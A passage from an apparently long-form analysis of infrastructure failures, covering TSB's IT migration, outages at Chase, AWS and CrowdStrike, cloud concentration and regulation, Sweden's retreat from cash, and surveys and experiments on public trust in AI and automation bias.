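The website and app remained nearly unusable until Thursday. Long phone waits lasted into June, and TSB did not return to normal until 10 December, 232 days after the move. Its emergency handbooks covered only the first 48 hours of an incident, and in its rehearsals TSB had assumed that staff would fix any fault within days.

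Criminals took advantage of the confusion, and fraud attacks peaked at 70 times their usual level. Customers have less reason to suspect a strange message when their bank is visibly in chaos. Paul Clarke, a photographer, told the BBC that he had been defrauded and had been unable to function financially for two weeks. TSB later refunded him, but he left the bank.

### What it cost, and how few people left

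According to TSB (2019), the failure cost it £330.2 million, or about two years of the savings Sabadell had hoped for. Repairing the systems took £122.4 million, and compensating customers and handling their complaints took £125.2 million. Fraud and operational losses came to £49.1 million, and most of the rest was fees that TSB waived. TSB expected to recover £153 million from SABIS, but Sabadell owned both companies, so that money would stay within the group.

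Customers made 225,492 complaints and received £32.7 million in redress, most commonly £150 each. In December 2022, more than four and a half years after the failure, the Bank of England announced that the two regulators had fined TSB £48.65 million.

Few customers left TSB. About 80,000 switched their accounts away in 2018, up from 50,000 in 2017, and the extra 30,000 were about 0.6 percent of its customers. Around 140,000 people joined or opened a new account in the same year. Even between April and June, when the trouble was at its worst, some 26,000 customers switched away while more than 20,000 arrived, according to the British consumer organisation Which? (2018).

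TSB's switching figures leave out anyone who opened an account elsewhere and kept the old one nearly empty. There can't have been very many of them, though, because the total in TSB's current accounts rose that year. Customers may have forgiven the bank, or they may have found it too much trouble to move their wages and bills. Leaving was also harder than usual at first, because the faults affected the industry's account-switching service at TSB.

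### JPMorgan Chase, 16 November 2026

TSB's failure mostly hurt TSB's own customers. A much shorter failure at a much larger American bank reached people who had no account there.

On Monday 16 November 2026, JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, began processing some transactions slowly. It blamed "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems", meaning computers that it ran itself, and said that there was no evidence of a cyberattack, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. An FBI official traced the problem to software that the bank had released earlier that day, according to a Fox Business report cited by Outlook India. Chase said that transactions were posting normally by the evening, but it did not say publicly that day what the release had changed.

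Payments at other banks slowed down too, including some over Zelle, a network that lets people send money from their phones to customers of other banks. Zelle holds no money itself, so a payment from a U.S. Bank customer to a Chase customer depends on both banks' ledgers. A Chase spokesman quoted by NDTV said the slowdown affected other banks only in transactions with Chase. A fault at Chase had also interrupted service for Zelle users in July 2023, while Zelle said its own network was working normally, according to Associated Press' *Unexplained outage at Chase Bank leads to interruptions at Zelle payment network* (2023).

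Chase insisted that this was "not a systemic issue". It was right that nothing had spread, since the other banks' computers went on working. But a very large bank can disrupt a lot of payments without anything spreading. Suppose one bank holds a fifth of all accounts and people pay each other at random. The share of payments that involve the bank at one end or both is

1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36

so a fault there delays 36 percent of all payments, and one in five of those that other banks' customers make. A bank with 1 percent of accounts would be involved in only about 2 percent. Chase was neither a failing link in a cascade nor a supplier to the other banks. It was simply at the other end of many of their customers' payments.

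Much of the day's alarming coverage relied on Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. According to Dina (2026), in *Chase blames a software bug for Monday’s US online banking outages*, reports about Chase peaked at nearly 5,000 at around 2 pm Eastern time, and about half concerned balances and transactions. IBTimes UK's *Is Chase Bank Down?* also lists more than 2,000 reports about Bank of America and over 1,000 each about Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank, but cautions that nobody had verified them.

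These reports help detect a problem but are a poor measure of its size. The 5,000 reports amount to about one for every 17,000 of Chase's 86 million customers, and presumably far more people had trouble. Some reports may also be about the wrong bank, because a Bank of America customer whose payment to a Chase customer is stuck will probably complain about Bank of America. Online rumours had predicted a "Great Blackout" for the following day, so people may have been unusually ready to report trouble. The evidence that some people couldn't use their cash cards or complete transactions in branches also comes from complaints on social media. If those complaints are accurate, the bank's statement that customers "still have access to their accounts and funds" was too optimistic.

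The failure was the third in a few days. A Microsoft outage had interrupted email and other services from Thursday to Saturday, and on Friday a fault in air-traffic equipment had grounded flights across the United States. Officials and the companies said that the three failures were unrelated. Such coincidences are fairly common. If serious failures hit large American institutions at random about twice a month, three would fall in the same calendar week roughly once every 20 months.

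The failures were alike in that each was linked to a change to a system. Microsoft said its trouble arose during an upgrade, officials attributed the air-traffic failure to a routine router upgrade, and the FBI official blamed Chase's failure on a new release. TSB was also changing its system when it failed. Institutions can't avoid this risk by leaving their software alone, since old software has faults that need correcting and weaknesses that attackers can learn. Being able to replace a system piece by piece helps people keep control of it, but that ability is worth much less if each replacement can stop the service.

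### How Amazon lost an address

Many banks rent computers and software from the same cloud supplier, Amazon Web Services (AWS). On 20 October 2025 a fault in its data centres in Northern Virginia interrupted services around the world.

The fault was in the system that keeps track of addresses. Computers on the internet find each other by numerical address, and a directory called the domain name system (DNS) matches names to those addresses. DynamoDB, an AWS database that many other services use, has so many machines that software updates its directory entry automatically. One program regularly draws up a new list of addresses. Three copies of a second program install the latest list, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

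InfoQ (2025) quotes Amazon's finding that the root cause was a hidden race condition, the same type of fault that had silenced FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003. It went like this:

1. One copy of the installing program became unusually slow. It had already checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it installed the list, that was no longer true.
2. Meanwhile another copy installed a much newer list and began deleting very old ones.
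3. The slow copy put its old list into use, replacing the newer one.
4. The second copy saw an old list and deleted it, which left the directory entry for DynamoDB empty.

Each program's task was sensible, but the empty entry left the system in a state that none of the three copies could correct, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) dates the start of the disruption to 11.48 pm Pacific time on 19 October. The DynamoDB database was working again by 2.40 am, but the wider disruption lasted until 2.20 pm, more than fourteen and a half hours in total. While the database was unreachable, the software that manages AWS's physical servers lost track of many of them. It then tried to re-register them all at once and fell so far behind that its requests expired before it could finish them. Engineers had no established procedure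 for this. They limited incoming work and restarted parts of the software. Later, automatic health checks began taking working equipment out of service, and the engineers turned that automation off until conditions had stabilised.

Particle News, a news-summary service, reports that AWS afterwards disabled both address programs worldwide until it could correct them. So even an automated system deep inside other infrastructure can sometimes be withdrawn. AWS could do this because a list of addresses keeps working for a while without updates, much as Braham's water tower kept supplying the town.

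The fault began just before 8 am British time on a Monday. Customers of Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, all part of Lloyds Banking Group, had trouble with their accounts, as did users of the American payment app Venmo and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The messaging service Signal was out for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS also has data centres in London, but some functions that its customers use worldwide run from Virginia, so a British bank could have depended on systems there without choosing to put anything there itself.

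### CrowdStrike and the missing wages

The AWS engineers could repair the fault for everybody from one place, but the computers that crashed because of CrowdStrike's faulty update on 19 July 2024 usually had to be repaired one at a time. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company's security software starts while a computer is still loading, so most of the machines crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the correction. A technician usually had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the bad file, and if the disk was encrypted, had to type in a 48-digit key first. At 15 minutes per machine, one person would need nearly 1,200 working years to repair them all.

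A supplier's small mistake can also take days to fix. In November 2023 The Clearing House, a company that passes batches of payments between American banks, sent some payment instructions with the customers' names and account numbers masked, so the banks couldn't tell whose they were. The error affected Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Chase, Truist and U.S. Bank, according to Fox Business' *Customers at major US banks hit with deposit delays*. The Clearing House said the error involved less than 1 percent of the day's volume on the national network for such payments, but that network carries over 100 million payments on a working day.

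The error happened on a Thursday, and some people were still waiting for their wages the following Tuesday, as CBS News' *Some bank customers still can't get their paychecks as direct-deposit woes persist* reports. The banks had to work out which payments were missing and send them again. Chase promised to refund overdraft fees caused by the error.

### Whether fewer suppliers means more danger

Having every bank run its own computers would not prevent all outages. TSB's system served only TSB, and Chase's fault was in equipment that Chase ran itself. A large supplier can afford more engineers than a small bank can and may fail less often, but when it does fail, its customers lose service at the same time.

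Suppose ten banks each run their own data centre and each is out of service for 10 hours a year. Together they have 100 bank-hours of outage, and the failures seldom overlap. If all ten move to one supplier that fails for 2 hours a year, the total drops to 20 bank-hours, but all ten are out at once. Each hour of outage may then do more harm per bank, because people can no longer borrow from a friend with a different bank or use a card from another bank. A simple model would have the harm per hour grow with the square of the number of banks that are down.

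| Invented case | Outage per bank each year | Bank-hours lost | Harm, if it grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate data centres | 10 hours | 100 | about 100 |
| One supplier | 2 hours | 20 | 200 |
| One better supplier | 30 minutes | 5 | 50 |

On this assumption, the shared supplier does no more harm than the separate data centres only if it is at least ten times as reliable, which here means failing for no more than 1 hour a year. If harm simply adds up, it only has to be more reliable than they are.

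The better assumption depends on the customer. Someone with accounts at two banks loses a backup when both banks move to the same supplier. But a customer with a single account and no cash is stuck whenever that bank fails, and is better off with 2 hours of outages a year than with 10. Relying on fewer suppliers can therefore help the people with the fewest alternatives on ordinary days, while making the worst outages more harmful to the country as a whole.

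The available figures suggest that banks fail more often than large suppliers. In March 2025 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published replies from nine of Britain's largest banks and building societies, which had at least 803 hours of unplanned outages between them from January 2023 to February 2025. That is an average of about 41 hours a year each. AWS lists five major failures in Northern Virginia between November 2020 and October 2025, or about one a year. Even if all five had lasted as long as the one in 2025, the average would be under 15 hours a year.

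This comparison is quite generous to AWS. The company decides which failures to list, and a bank that rents its computers still has its own software, which can fail as Chase's did. Outside suppliers also caused some of the 803 hours. I read the numbers as evidence that concentration isn't always worse, but not as evidence that it is safe.

Banks can try to keep the benefits of a large supplier while avoiding some of the risk by running a second copy of their services in another region or with another company. InfoQ notes that the AWS failure prompted discussion of these options. A second copy costs money to run, though, and staff have to keep it matched to the first. TSB had two data centres and didn't discover that they differed until customers were using them.

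### What regulators have done

For a long time, financial regulators supervised banks but mostly not the technology companies banks relied on. The European Union changed this with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, report serious incidents, test their systems and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports an important service.

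DORA also lets European regulators oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. They can inspect these companies and, if one refuses to cooperate, fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover each day for up to six months. But they can only recommend changes to how a supplier runs its systems. If a supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of it.

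Britain has similar rules for "critical third parties". They took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply only to companies that the Treasury designates, and a year later it had not designated any. After the AWS failure, members of Parliament asked why it had not designated Amazon. Since March 2025, British banks have had to meet a separate standard. They must set a limit on how much disruption to each important service is tolerable, and show that they can stay within it even in a severe incident.

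Inspectors would probably not have found Amazon's race condition, which the company's own engineers had missed. Rules can do more to speed up a bank's recovery, for instance by making it practise running without a supplier. Regulators could already punish a bank for managing a supplier badly, as the British fines on TSB show. But those fines came long after customers needed help, and they were small compared with the £330 million the failure had already cost.

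The requirement for an exit plan is sensible but easy to satisfy on paper. TSB was leaving a supplier when it moved off Lloyds's systems, and it had more than two years to prepare and a new system to move to. If European authorities ever used their last resort against a large cloud company, hundreds of banks would have to attempt a similar move at the same time, probably with much less notice.

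## Cash in Sweden: keeping an alternative to electronic payment

In most countries, shoppers whose cards stop working can pay in cash, but in Sweden that is becoming harder. The share of Swedes who had paid in cash for their last purchase in a shop fell from 40 percent in 2010 to 10 percent in 2023 and 5 percent in September 2025, according to *Payments Report 2026* (2026) from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. The latest survey covered 2,008 people.

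Cash declined in Sweden through separate decisions by shoppers, shops and banks, most of them sensible for whoever made them. Nobody decided to abolish it. The Swedish government's 2026 bill to protect cash, *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt*, restates a long-standing official aim that everyone should be able to withdraw cash at a reasonable price.

### How cash became harder to use

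Shoppers mostly moved to cards. They paid by card, including cards on their phones, for about 92 percent of their latest purchases in shops. Swish, an app that moves money between bank accounts, replaced much of the cash that people used to hand to each other. In the 2025 survey, 91 percent of respondents had used it in the past month.

Swedish notes and coins are legal tender, but according to the Riksbank, businesses can generally choose not to accept them. It advises those that refuse cash to tell customers in advance, for example with a sign at the entrance. About one in three people who had wanted to pay in cash at a shop had found that the shop didn't accept it.

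According to the government's bill, 71 percent of retailers, restaurants and hairdressers still accepted cash, as did 85 percent of shops selling essential goods. Just over 40 percent of the businesses that refused cash had stopped accepting it in the past five years. Their main reason was security, followed by the time it takes to handle cash and the difficulty of paying it into a bank.

Six large banks are legally required to provide cash services, but none of them now does so at its own branches. They leave the work to Bankomat, a cash-machine company they partly own. The number of places where shops can deposit their takings over a bank counter fell by about 85 percent between 2017 and 2024. Deposit machines don't accept coins, and the Riksbank puts their limits at around 500 to 1,000 kronor (£40 to £80) a day, which is too little for many shops.

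A shop that takes more cash usually needs a security company to collect it and deliver change. In most of the country, only Loomis offers this service, and it has no legal duty to continue. Shops therefore depend on a shared supplier for cash too, and could become unable to handle it even if no computer fails.

Something similar happened in 2025, when Bankomat began filling its cash machines itself instead of having Loomis do it. Between May and September, up to 30 percent of the machines were out of service at times, and some counties had only one or a few still working. The banks still met the legal standard for withdrawals, which requires 99.7 percent of the population to live within 25 kilometres of a place to get cash.

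The banks met the requirement largely because the tills of ICA supermarkets count as places to withdraw cash. By December these tills made up about 41 percent of all such places. But only customers of two banks can use them, and only when staff think there is enough cash in the till. That cash comes mainly from customers' purchases, so the tills become a less reliable substitute for cash machines as cash use falls.

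### Why the cost rises as people leave

The government explains that as fewer customers pay in cash, sellers have less reason to accept it and each cash payment costs more. It gives no figures for that cost, but an invented example shows how the feedback works. Suppose a security company charges 30,000 kronor a month to send a van round a town's shops, which split the bill equally.

| Invented stage | Shops taking cash | Cash payments per shop each month | Van cost per shop (kronor) | Van cost per payment (kronor) |
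|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.50 |
| Customers pay in cash half as often | 20 | 500 | 1,500 | 3 |
| Half the shops stop taking cash | 10 | 500 | 3,000 | 6 |
| Customers carry less cash | 10 | 250 | 3,000 | 12 |

The van costs the same throughout, but the cost per payment rises eightfold. Each shop that stops taking cash saves 1,500 kronor a month, which the remaining shops then have to cover. Eventually they stop taking cash too, or the van company gives up the route.

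The spiral continues only if people give up cash more readily than they change shops. If the customers of the ten shops that stopped accepting cash had taken it to the other ten, those shops would have had 1,000 cash payments each, and the cost would have fallen back to 3 kronor. But most Swedes already have a card with them, so they would probably pay by card rather than change shops.

Almost half of the people in the Riksbank's survey disliked the decline of cash, but only 5 percent had used it for their last purchase. Someone can want cash to remain available yet leave it to others to use, because one person's purchases make almost no difference to the cost of transporting it. This is roughly how a country can lose an alternative that many of its people would like to keep.

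### The law on accepting cash

The Riksbank wanted the government to intervene, and its governor, Erik Thedéen, supported a duty to accept cash for essential goods, citing cyberattacks and the power cuts in southern Europe, according to Finextra's *Sweden's central bank comes down hard in favour of cash payments*. The Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)* records that parliament approved the government's bill, and the law took effect on 1 July 2026.

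The Swedish law *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026) requires food shops and pharmacies to accept cash at staffed tills. A customer can use up to 25 coins and pay up to a tenth of an official index amount, a limit the Greek news site Dnews puts at 5,920 kronor. A shop is exempt if it cannot keep the premises safe, or if the cost of handling cash would force it to close. A shop may also refuse an individual payment for an acceptable reason, such as a full till.

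The duty does not cover kiosks, petrol stations or food shops that have only self-service tills. A supermarket could therefore avoid the duty by switching entirely to self-service tills, which it might do anyway to save on wages. The Riksbank had asked for the law to include staffed petrol stations, since people may need fuel for essential journeys in a crisis.

The Council on Legislation, which reviews Swedish bills before they go to parliament, advised against the duty. It called the duty unnecessary because nearly all food shops and pharmacies already accepted cash, and ineffective because no authority would check compliance, there were no penalties, and customers could not enforce it against a shop. The government answered that preserving the existing arrangements would be cheaper than rebuilding them after shops had dropped cash.

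The Council's point about enforcement seems right to me, but widespread acceptance today is a poor reason to wait. In the invented town, all 20 shops were still taking cash when their costs had already doubled. However, the law does not bring customers back. If it had forced all 20 shops to keep taking cash, the van would still have cost them 6 kronor per payment once each shop was down to 250 payments a month.

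Norway has a stronger rule. Since October 2024, customers there have had a right to pay in cash in most staffed shops, not only those selling food and medicine. Dnews reports that companies can be fined up to 4 percent of annual turnover or 25 million Norwegian kroner, whereas Sweden has no fines. The Riksbank cites a 2024 figure showing that only 2 percent of Norwegians had used cash for their last purchase in a shop. That figure is too early to show the new rule's effect, but it suggests that shops may have to keep accepting cash for very few customers.

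### What households should keep at home

In March 2026 the Riksbank advised people to keep 1,000 kronor in cash for each adult, enough for about a week of essential purchases. Computer Weekly's *Sweden recommends citizens keep £81 in cash per adult* adds that households should have two cards from different networks and access to a phone payment service such as Swish, which uses different infrastructure from the cards. They should also pay in cash now and then so that the cash-handling system stays in use.

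People have to follow this advice before an emergency. Sweden has about 8 million adults and roughly 2,000 places with a cash machine. If every adult went to withdraw 1,000 kronor after cards stopped working, and each place had one machine that took a minute per customer, the queues would last nearly three days. Even if the machines still had power and a connection to the banks, they would run out of notes long before then.

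A family that keeps 2,000 kronor at home and pays for everything by card is well prepared for an outage, but it doesn't help shops spread the cost of transporting cash over more payments. The advice to use cash regularly may therefore matter more than the advice to store it, though it is also easier to ignore.

### Making cards work without a connection

Sweden has also tried to make card payments less likely to fail. A shop's terminal normally contacts the customer's bank for approval. In an offline payment, the card's chip can check the PIN, and the terminal stores the transaction and sends it when the connection returns.

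The companies involved began offering offline card payments on 1 July 2026, the deadline the Riksbank had set. According to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026), the service covers food, medicine and fuel at staffed petrol stations, and works with most Visa and Mastercard cards that seven participating banks have issued to adults. It is meant to let people keep buying essentials during a disruption of up to seven days. They need a physical card and its PIN, which is inconvenient for the 18 percent of people whose last purchase in a shop was with a card on their phone. The Riksbank and Swish are still studying whether Swish could work offline.

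The main difficulty is that the bank can't check a customer's balance during the outage. Somebody with 500 kronor in the account could spend it in one shop and again in the next. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* (2025) listed the questions still to settle, including abuse and who should bear the losses. The Riksbank's announcement of the finished service does not explain how the companies settled those two questions.

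For most Swedes, a card that works without the internet is probably a better fallback than cash, because they already carry the card and know how to use it. But it may speed up the decline of cash by removing one of the best reasons people have for carrying it. People who told the Riksbank that they needed cash said they wanted it for crises and technical problems, such as an internet failure.

### Whether cash helps in a crisis

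People want more cash when they are frightened. *Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025), a study for the European Central Bank, estimated how many euro banknotes central banks would have issued without several recent crises and compared this with what they did issue. In the 90 days from 24 January 2020, as the pandemic reached Europe, central banks issued on average about €616 million more each day than they took back. Without the pandemic, the daily figure would have been an estimated €320 million.

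A repeat of the exercise for Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Finland covered the month after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Daily net issuance was about €38 million, 36 percent more than otherwise expected. Demand was most unusual in the euro countries closest to Ukraine and Russia, which supports the idea that people were preparing for trouble.

These results show that people wanted cash, but not whether it helped them. During the pandemic, people held more cash but spent less of it. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal is a better test, because many people there could not pay electronically for hours.

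Faella and Zamora-Pérez report that card spending in the areas without power fell by 41 to 42 percent that day. BBVA Research's *El apagon en tiempo real* (2025), a Spanish bank's study of its customers, found that cash withdrawals were 25 percent lower in the affected provinces than on ordinary Mondays in April 2024, and 67 percent higher in provinces that still had power. Withdrawals on the mainland jumped over the next two days, after power returned. Many people had evidently wanted cash when they couldn't get it, so it mainly helped those who already had some.

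Cash could not have replaced all the missing card payments, because customers can't use it at a shop that has closed. *El impacto del apagón del 28 de abril de 2025* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025), a study for Spain's central bank, attributes the fall in retail payments mainly to businesses being unable to trade. Card records also don't show what people bought with cash, so CaixaBank Research (2025) warns that its estimate of the fall in restaurant spending is a maximum.

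Spain was also better prepared than Sweden would be. In 2025, 57 percent of Spanish consumers still paid mainly in cash in shops, according to Banco de España's *El efectivo sigue siendo el medio de pago principal* (2025). Many of them therefore had notes in their wallets when the power failed, and the shops had change in their tills. In a similar blackout in Sweden, far fewer people would have enough cash to buy dinner.

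### The case against keeping it

Cash payments often depend on electricity, because cash machines, electronic tills and barcode scanners stop in a power cut. A small grocer can add up the prices on paper, but a supermarket with thousands of products and electric doors may have to close. Cash is more useful when a bank or payment network fails and the shop still has power, as during JPMorgan Chase's software fault in 2026. Offline cards would also help most in such failures, although neither they nor cash machines can help every customer of a bank whose own systems have failed.

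Cost is another serious objection. The Swedish Bankers' Association told the government that there was no viable business model for cash services and that the state should be responsible for the basic infrastructure. Pharmacies objected that they couldn't easily absorb extra costs, because the state fixes the prices and margins of most of the medicines they sell. The government replied that the duty would not raise costs for shops that already took cash. Several public bodies and business groups criticised the government for not setting out the costs in more detail. This criticism was fair, because a shop's cost per payment can rise even if it handles cash the same way as before.

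Sweden has left most of the cost of keeping cash as a seldom-used fallback with banks and shops, which will presumably pass some of it on to customers who pay by card. Those customers benefit from the fallback too, but shops with many cash customers bear more of the cost than shops with few.

Cash also helps criminals, because it leaves no record of who paid whom. Swedish police think that criminals and others move billions of kronor out of the country in cash each year, often to launder it. Shops that handle cash run a higher risk of robbery, although the number of reported shop robberies has nearly halved. These are good reasons to restrict large cash payments, but much weaker reasons to stop small ones, such as buying bread with a 100-kronor note. The Riksbank has proposed a limit of 10,000 kronor on cash purchases in shops.

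Most people prefer cards, and seven in ten say they could manage without cash. Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, argued that some people who depend on cash would gain more from digital services that are easier to use. This may well be true for somebody who struggles with a banking app. Such services would spare them trips to a cash machine, but would not help them during an outage.

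### Who loses first

Sweden's move away from cash disadvantages people who depend on it even when electronic payment systems are working. According to a motion in the Riksdag, digital payments do not work at all for up to a million people, mainly older people and those with certain disabilities. That would be nearly a tenth of the population, though the figure may be too high because it comes from politicians arguing for cash. But RTÉ, which describes the change as mostly smooth, also found that opposition came mainly from elderly people.

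Electronic payment is particularly awkward for people who need help with shopping. A woman who can't leave her flat can give a neighbour a 200-kronor note and ask for the change, but if she uses a card she also has to share her PIN, which gives the neighbour access to the money in her account. People without an account have no card to hand over. Rules against money laundering can lead banks to turn people away, so the Riksbank wants banks to look for ways to reduce the risk a customer poses before they refuse or close an account.

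Swedish law lets banks leave up to 0.3 percent of the population more than 25 kilometres from a place to withdraw cash. About 80 percent of the people who live that far away are in four northern counties. The rule gives city dwellers little protection. The supervising agency calculated that banks could close 838 cash machines in Sweden's three largest cities and still comply, because a single machine can put a whole city within 25 kilometres of cash.

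## Whether people's need for automated services outweighs their fear of them

Many Swedes dislike the decline of cash but pay by card anyway. Surveys show a similar split over AI, with large shares of the public saying it worries them even as more people use it every year. This use does not by itself show that people need automation more than they fear it, or that its risks are acceptable.

Surveys can measure fairly well whether people fear automation and whether they use it anyway. Whether its benefits justify the risk is a separate question that depends on how much good the automation does, what people could use instead, and who gets hurt when it fails.

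### What people tell pollsters

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent survey, which covers 48,340 people in 47 countries. Only 46 percent were willing to trust AI, for instance by relying on its output or sharing information with it, but 66 percent used it regularly. The consulting firm KPMG helped pay for the survey, which researchers at the University of Melbourne ran independently.

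The researchers call the other 54 percent wary, which makes the public sound more hostile than it is, because that group includes the 19 percent who were neither willing nor unwilling to trust AI as well as the roughly 35 percent who were unwilling. Acceptance is also weaker than the 72 percent figure suggests, since more than half of those who accept AI do so only moderately.

A survey from late 2022 covered 17 of the same countries. Over the next two years, the share of people there who felt worried about AI rose from 49 to 62 percent, and the share willing to rely on it fell from 52 to 43 percent. Meanwhile, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 percent. The two surveys sampled different people, so they can't show whether the new users were the ones who became worried.

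In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). Pew found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 to 52 percent between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and has hardly changed since. Meanwhile, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 percent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently.

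Pew finished its June survey a month before the attacks on American water utilities. In a poll published in October, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Gottfried and colleagues had found 63 percent in February. The two polls offered different answer choices, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of a sudden rise in alarm after the summer's events.

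ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Fifty-seven percent called AI bad for society, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, and 62 percent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. The last figure is unusual because it directly measures fear of dependence.

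Europeans seem calmer, at least about machines at work. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2024), a survey of 26,415 people in all 27 member states, found that 62 percent viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively, almost the same as in 2017, while 84 percent thought these technologies needed careful management. Only 48 percent wanted them used more widely outside work, and 43 percent did not. Opinions depended heavily on the task. About two-thirds liked using digital technology to make workers safer, but 78 percent disliked using it to fire them automatically.

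None of these surveys asked about automation in water, banking or energy, so they are only indirect evidence of how people see it, though they are good evidence about chatbots. Gillespie and colleagues asked each person about one of four subjects: AI in general, AI that generates text and images, AI in healthcare or AI in hiring. About half of their respondents didn't know that social media relies on AI, although 90 percent used social media. People presumably know even less about the protective relays in power grids, which few of them have seen and most of which use no AI.

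### Why people use what they don't trust

In Gillespie's figures, the share of people who use AI is 20 percentage points higher than the share willing to trust it, so at least 20 percent of people use AI without being willing to trust it.

Many of them may see no contradiction. In the same survey, 65 percent thought AI systems could provide accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52 percent thought they were safe and ethical. A person can reasonably use a chatbot to draft a letter but refuse to upload a bank statement to it.

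People can also gain from a technology they think harms everybody else. In the ABC poll, 50 percent said AI was good for them personally, while 42 percent said it was good for society. The Los Angeles Times quotes Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who regularly uses AI to prepare assignments and is deeply concerned about its effects on children. If she stopped, she would have more work in the evenings and the children would be no safer. We can therefore infer very little from her use of AI about whether she thinks its spread is a good idea.

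Other people feel they have little choice. Half of the employees in Gillespie's survey thought they would be left behind if they didn't use AI, and over three-quarters of the students had felt unable to complete their work without it. In an Ipsos poll described in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 63 percent of Americans said that AI products made them nervous, while the public saw the technology's spread as almost inevitable. When people use something under that sort of pressure, it suggests that refusing would put them at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that they approve of it.

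Some people use AI willingly, though. People who trusted AI more also tended to use it more, with a correlation of 0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In a Pew survey, about 30 percent of American adults, or about six in ten chatbot users, said chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5 percent said chatbots hurt it. Half of American adults didn't use chatbots at all, so people can still refuse them. That group may be shrinking, since NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51 to 38 percent between April and November 2025.

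A household can't use electricity without also using the automation that comes with it, such as relays. Its electricity use therefore shows that it wants electricity, but almost nothing about its opinion of the relays.

### The emergency robot and the forecasting model

Unlike surveys, which record what people say about machines in general, experiments can show what people do after a particular machine makes a mistake. Two well-known experiments on this gave opposite results.

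In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead 26 volunteers, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove around in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot was pointing towards an exit they had not used. They could have left by the door they had come in through, but all 26 followed the robot.

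In a small follow-up, the robot pointed six more people towards a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Two squeezed in, two stood beside the robot until a researcher fetched them, and two left by the route they knew.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and human ones, usually their own. In some of the studies, participants predicted how well business students would do on their course and earned money for accurate forecasts. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, including wrong ones, were much less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen that it was more accurate than they were. They judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own and earned less as a result.

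The difference probably has a lot to do with the alternatives people had. Dietvorst's participants had plenty of time and felt comfortable using their own judgement instead. Robinette's participants had seconds to choose a route through smoke, and the robot carried a sign identifying it as an emergency guide. They may have assumed it had information about the fire that they lacked.

The mistakes also differed. A bad forecast is direct evidence that the next one may be bad, whereas a robot's detour on the way to a meeting is weaker evidence about whether it can find a fire exit. Some volunteers may not have recognised the detour as a fault.

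All 26 volunteers in Robinette's experiment followed the robot, but the result is less certain than it appears because only 13 of them had seen it perform badly. If a fifth of the population would refuse to follow such a robot, a sample of 13 would still include none of those people about one time in 18. The volunteers may also have trusted the researchers not to let a robot lead them into danger. When the team simulated emergencies on a computer screen, people were more reluctant to follow a robot that had already failed.

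Later studies support parts of both results. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) had people forecast demand for surgery with advice that supposedly came from either a person or a computer. After one piece of bad advice, people discounted the computer's advice more than the person's, much as Dietvorst's team would have predicted. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often preferred advice from an algorithm when they had not watched it fail. When Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had a robot disagree at random with people's decisions in simulated drone strikes, participants changed their minds more than half the time.

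In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), about three-quarters of participants chose to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly, compared with about a third of those who could not adjust them at all. Allowing small adjustments can therefore help people accept a good system, but an override button can also make people comfortable with a machine without giving them much control over it.

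### Automation bias

Robinette's volunteers may have shown automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Psychologists usually distinguish between acting on a machine's bad advice and missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

In a simulated cockpit experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students watched a set of gauges that were always correct, and some also had a computer that usually told them when something needed attention. Students with the computer responded to only 59 percent of the events it failed to mention, while students without one responded to 97 percent of those events. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time. FirstEnergy's operators also missed problems in 2003, when they took a lack of alarms from their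 broken software to mean that the grid was running normally.

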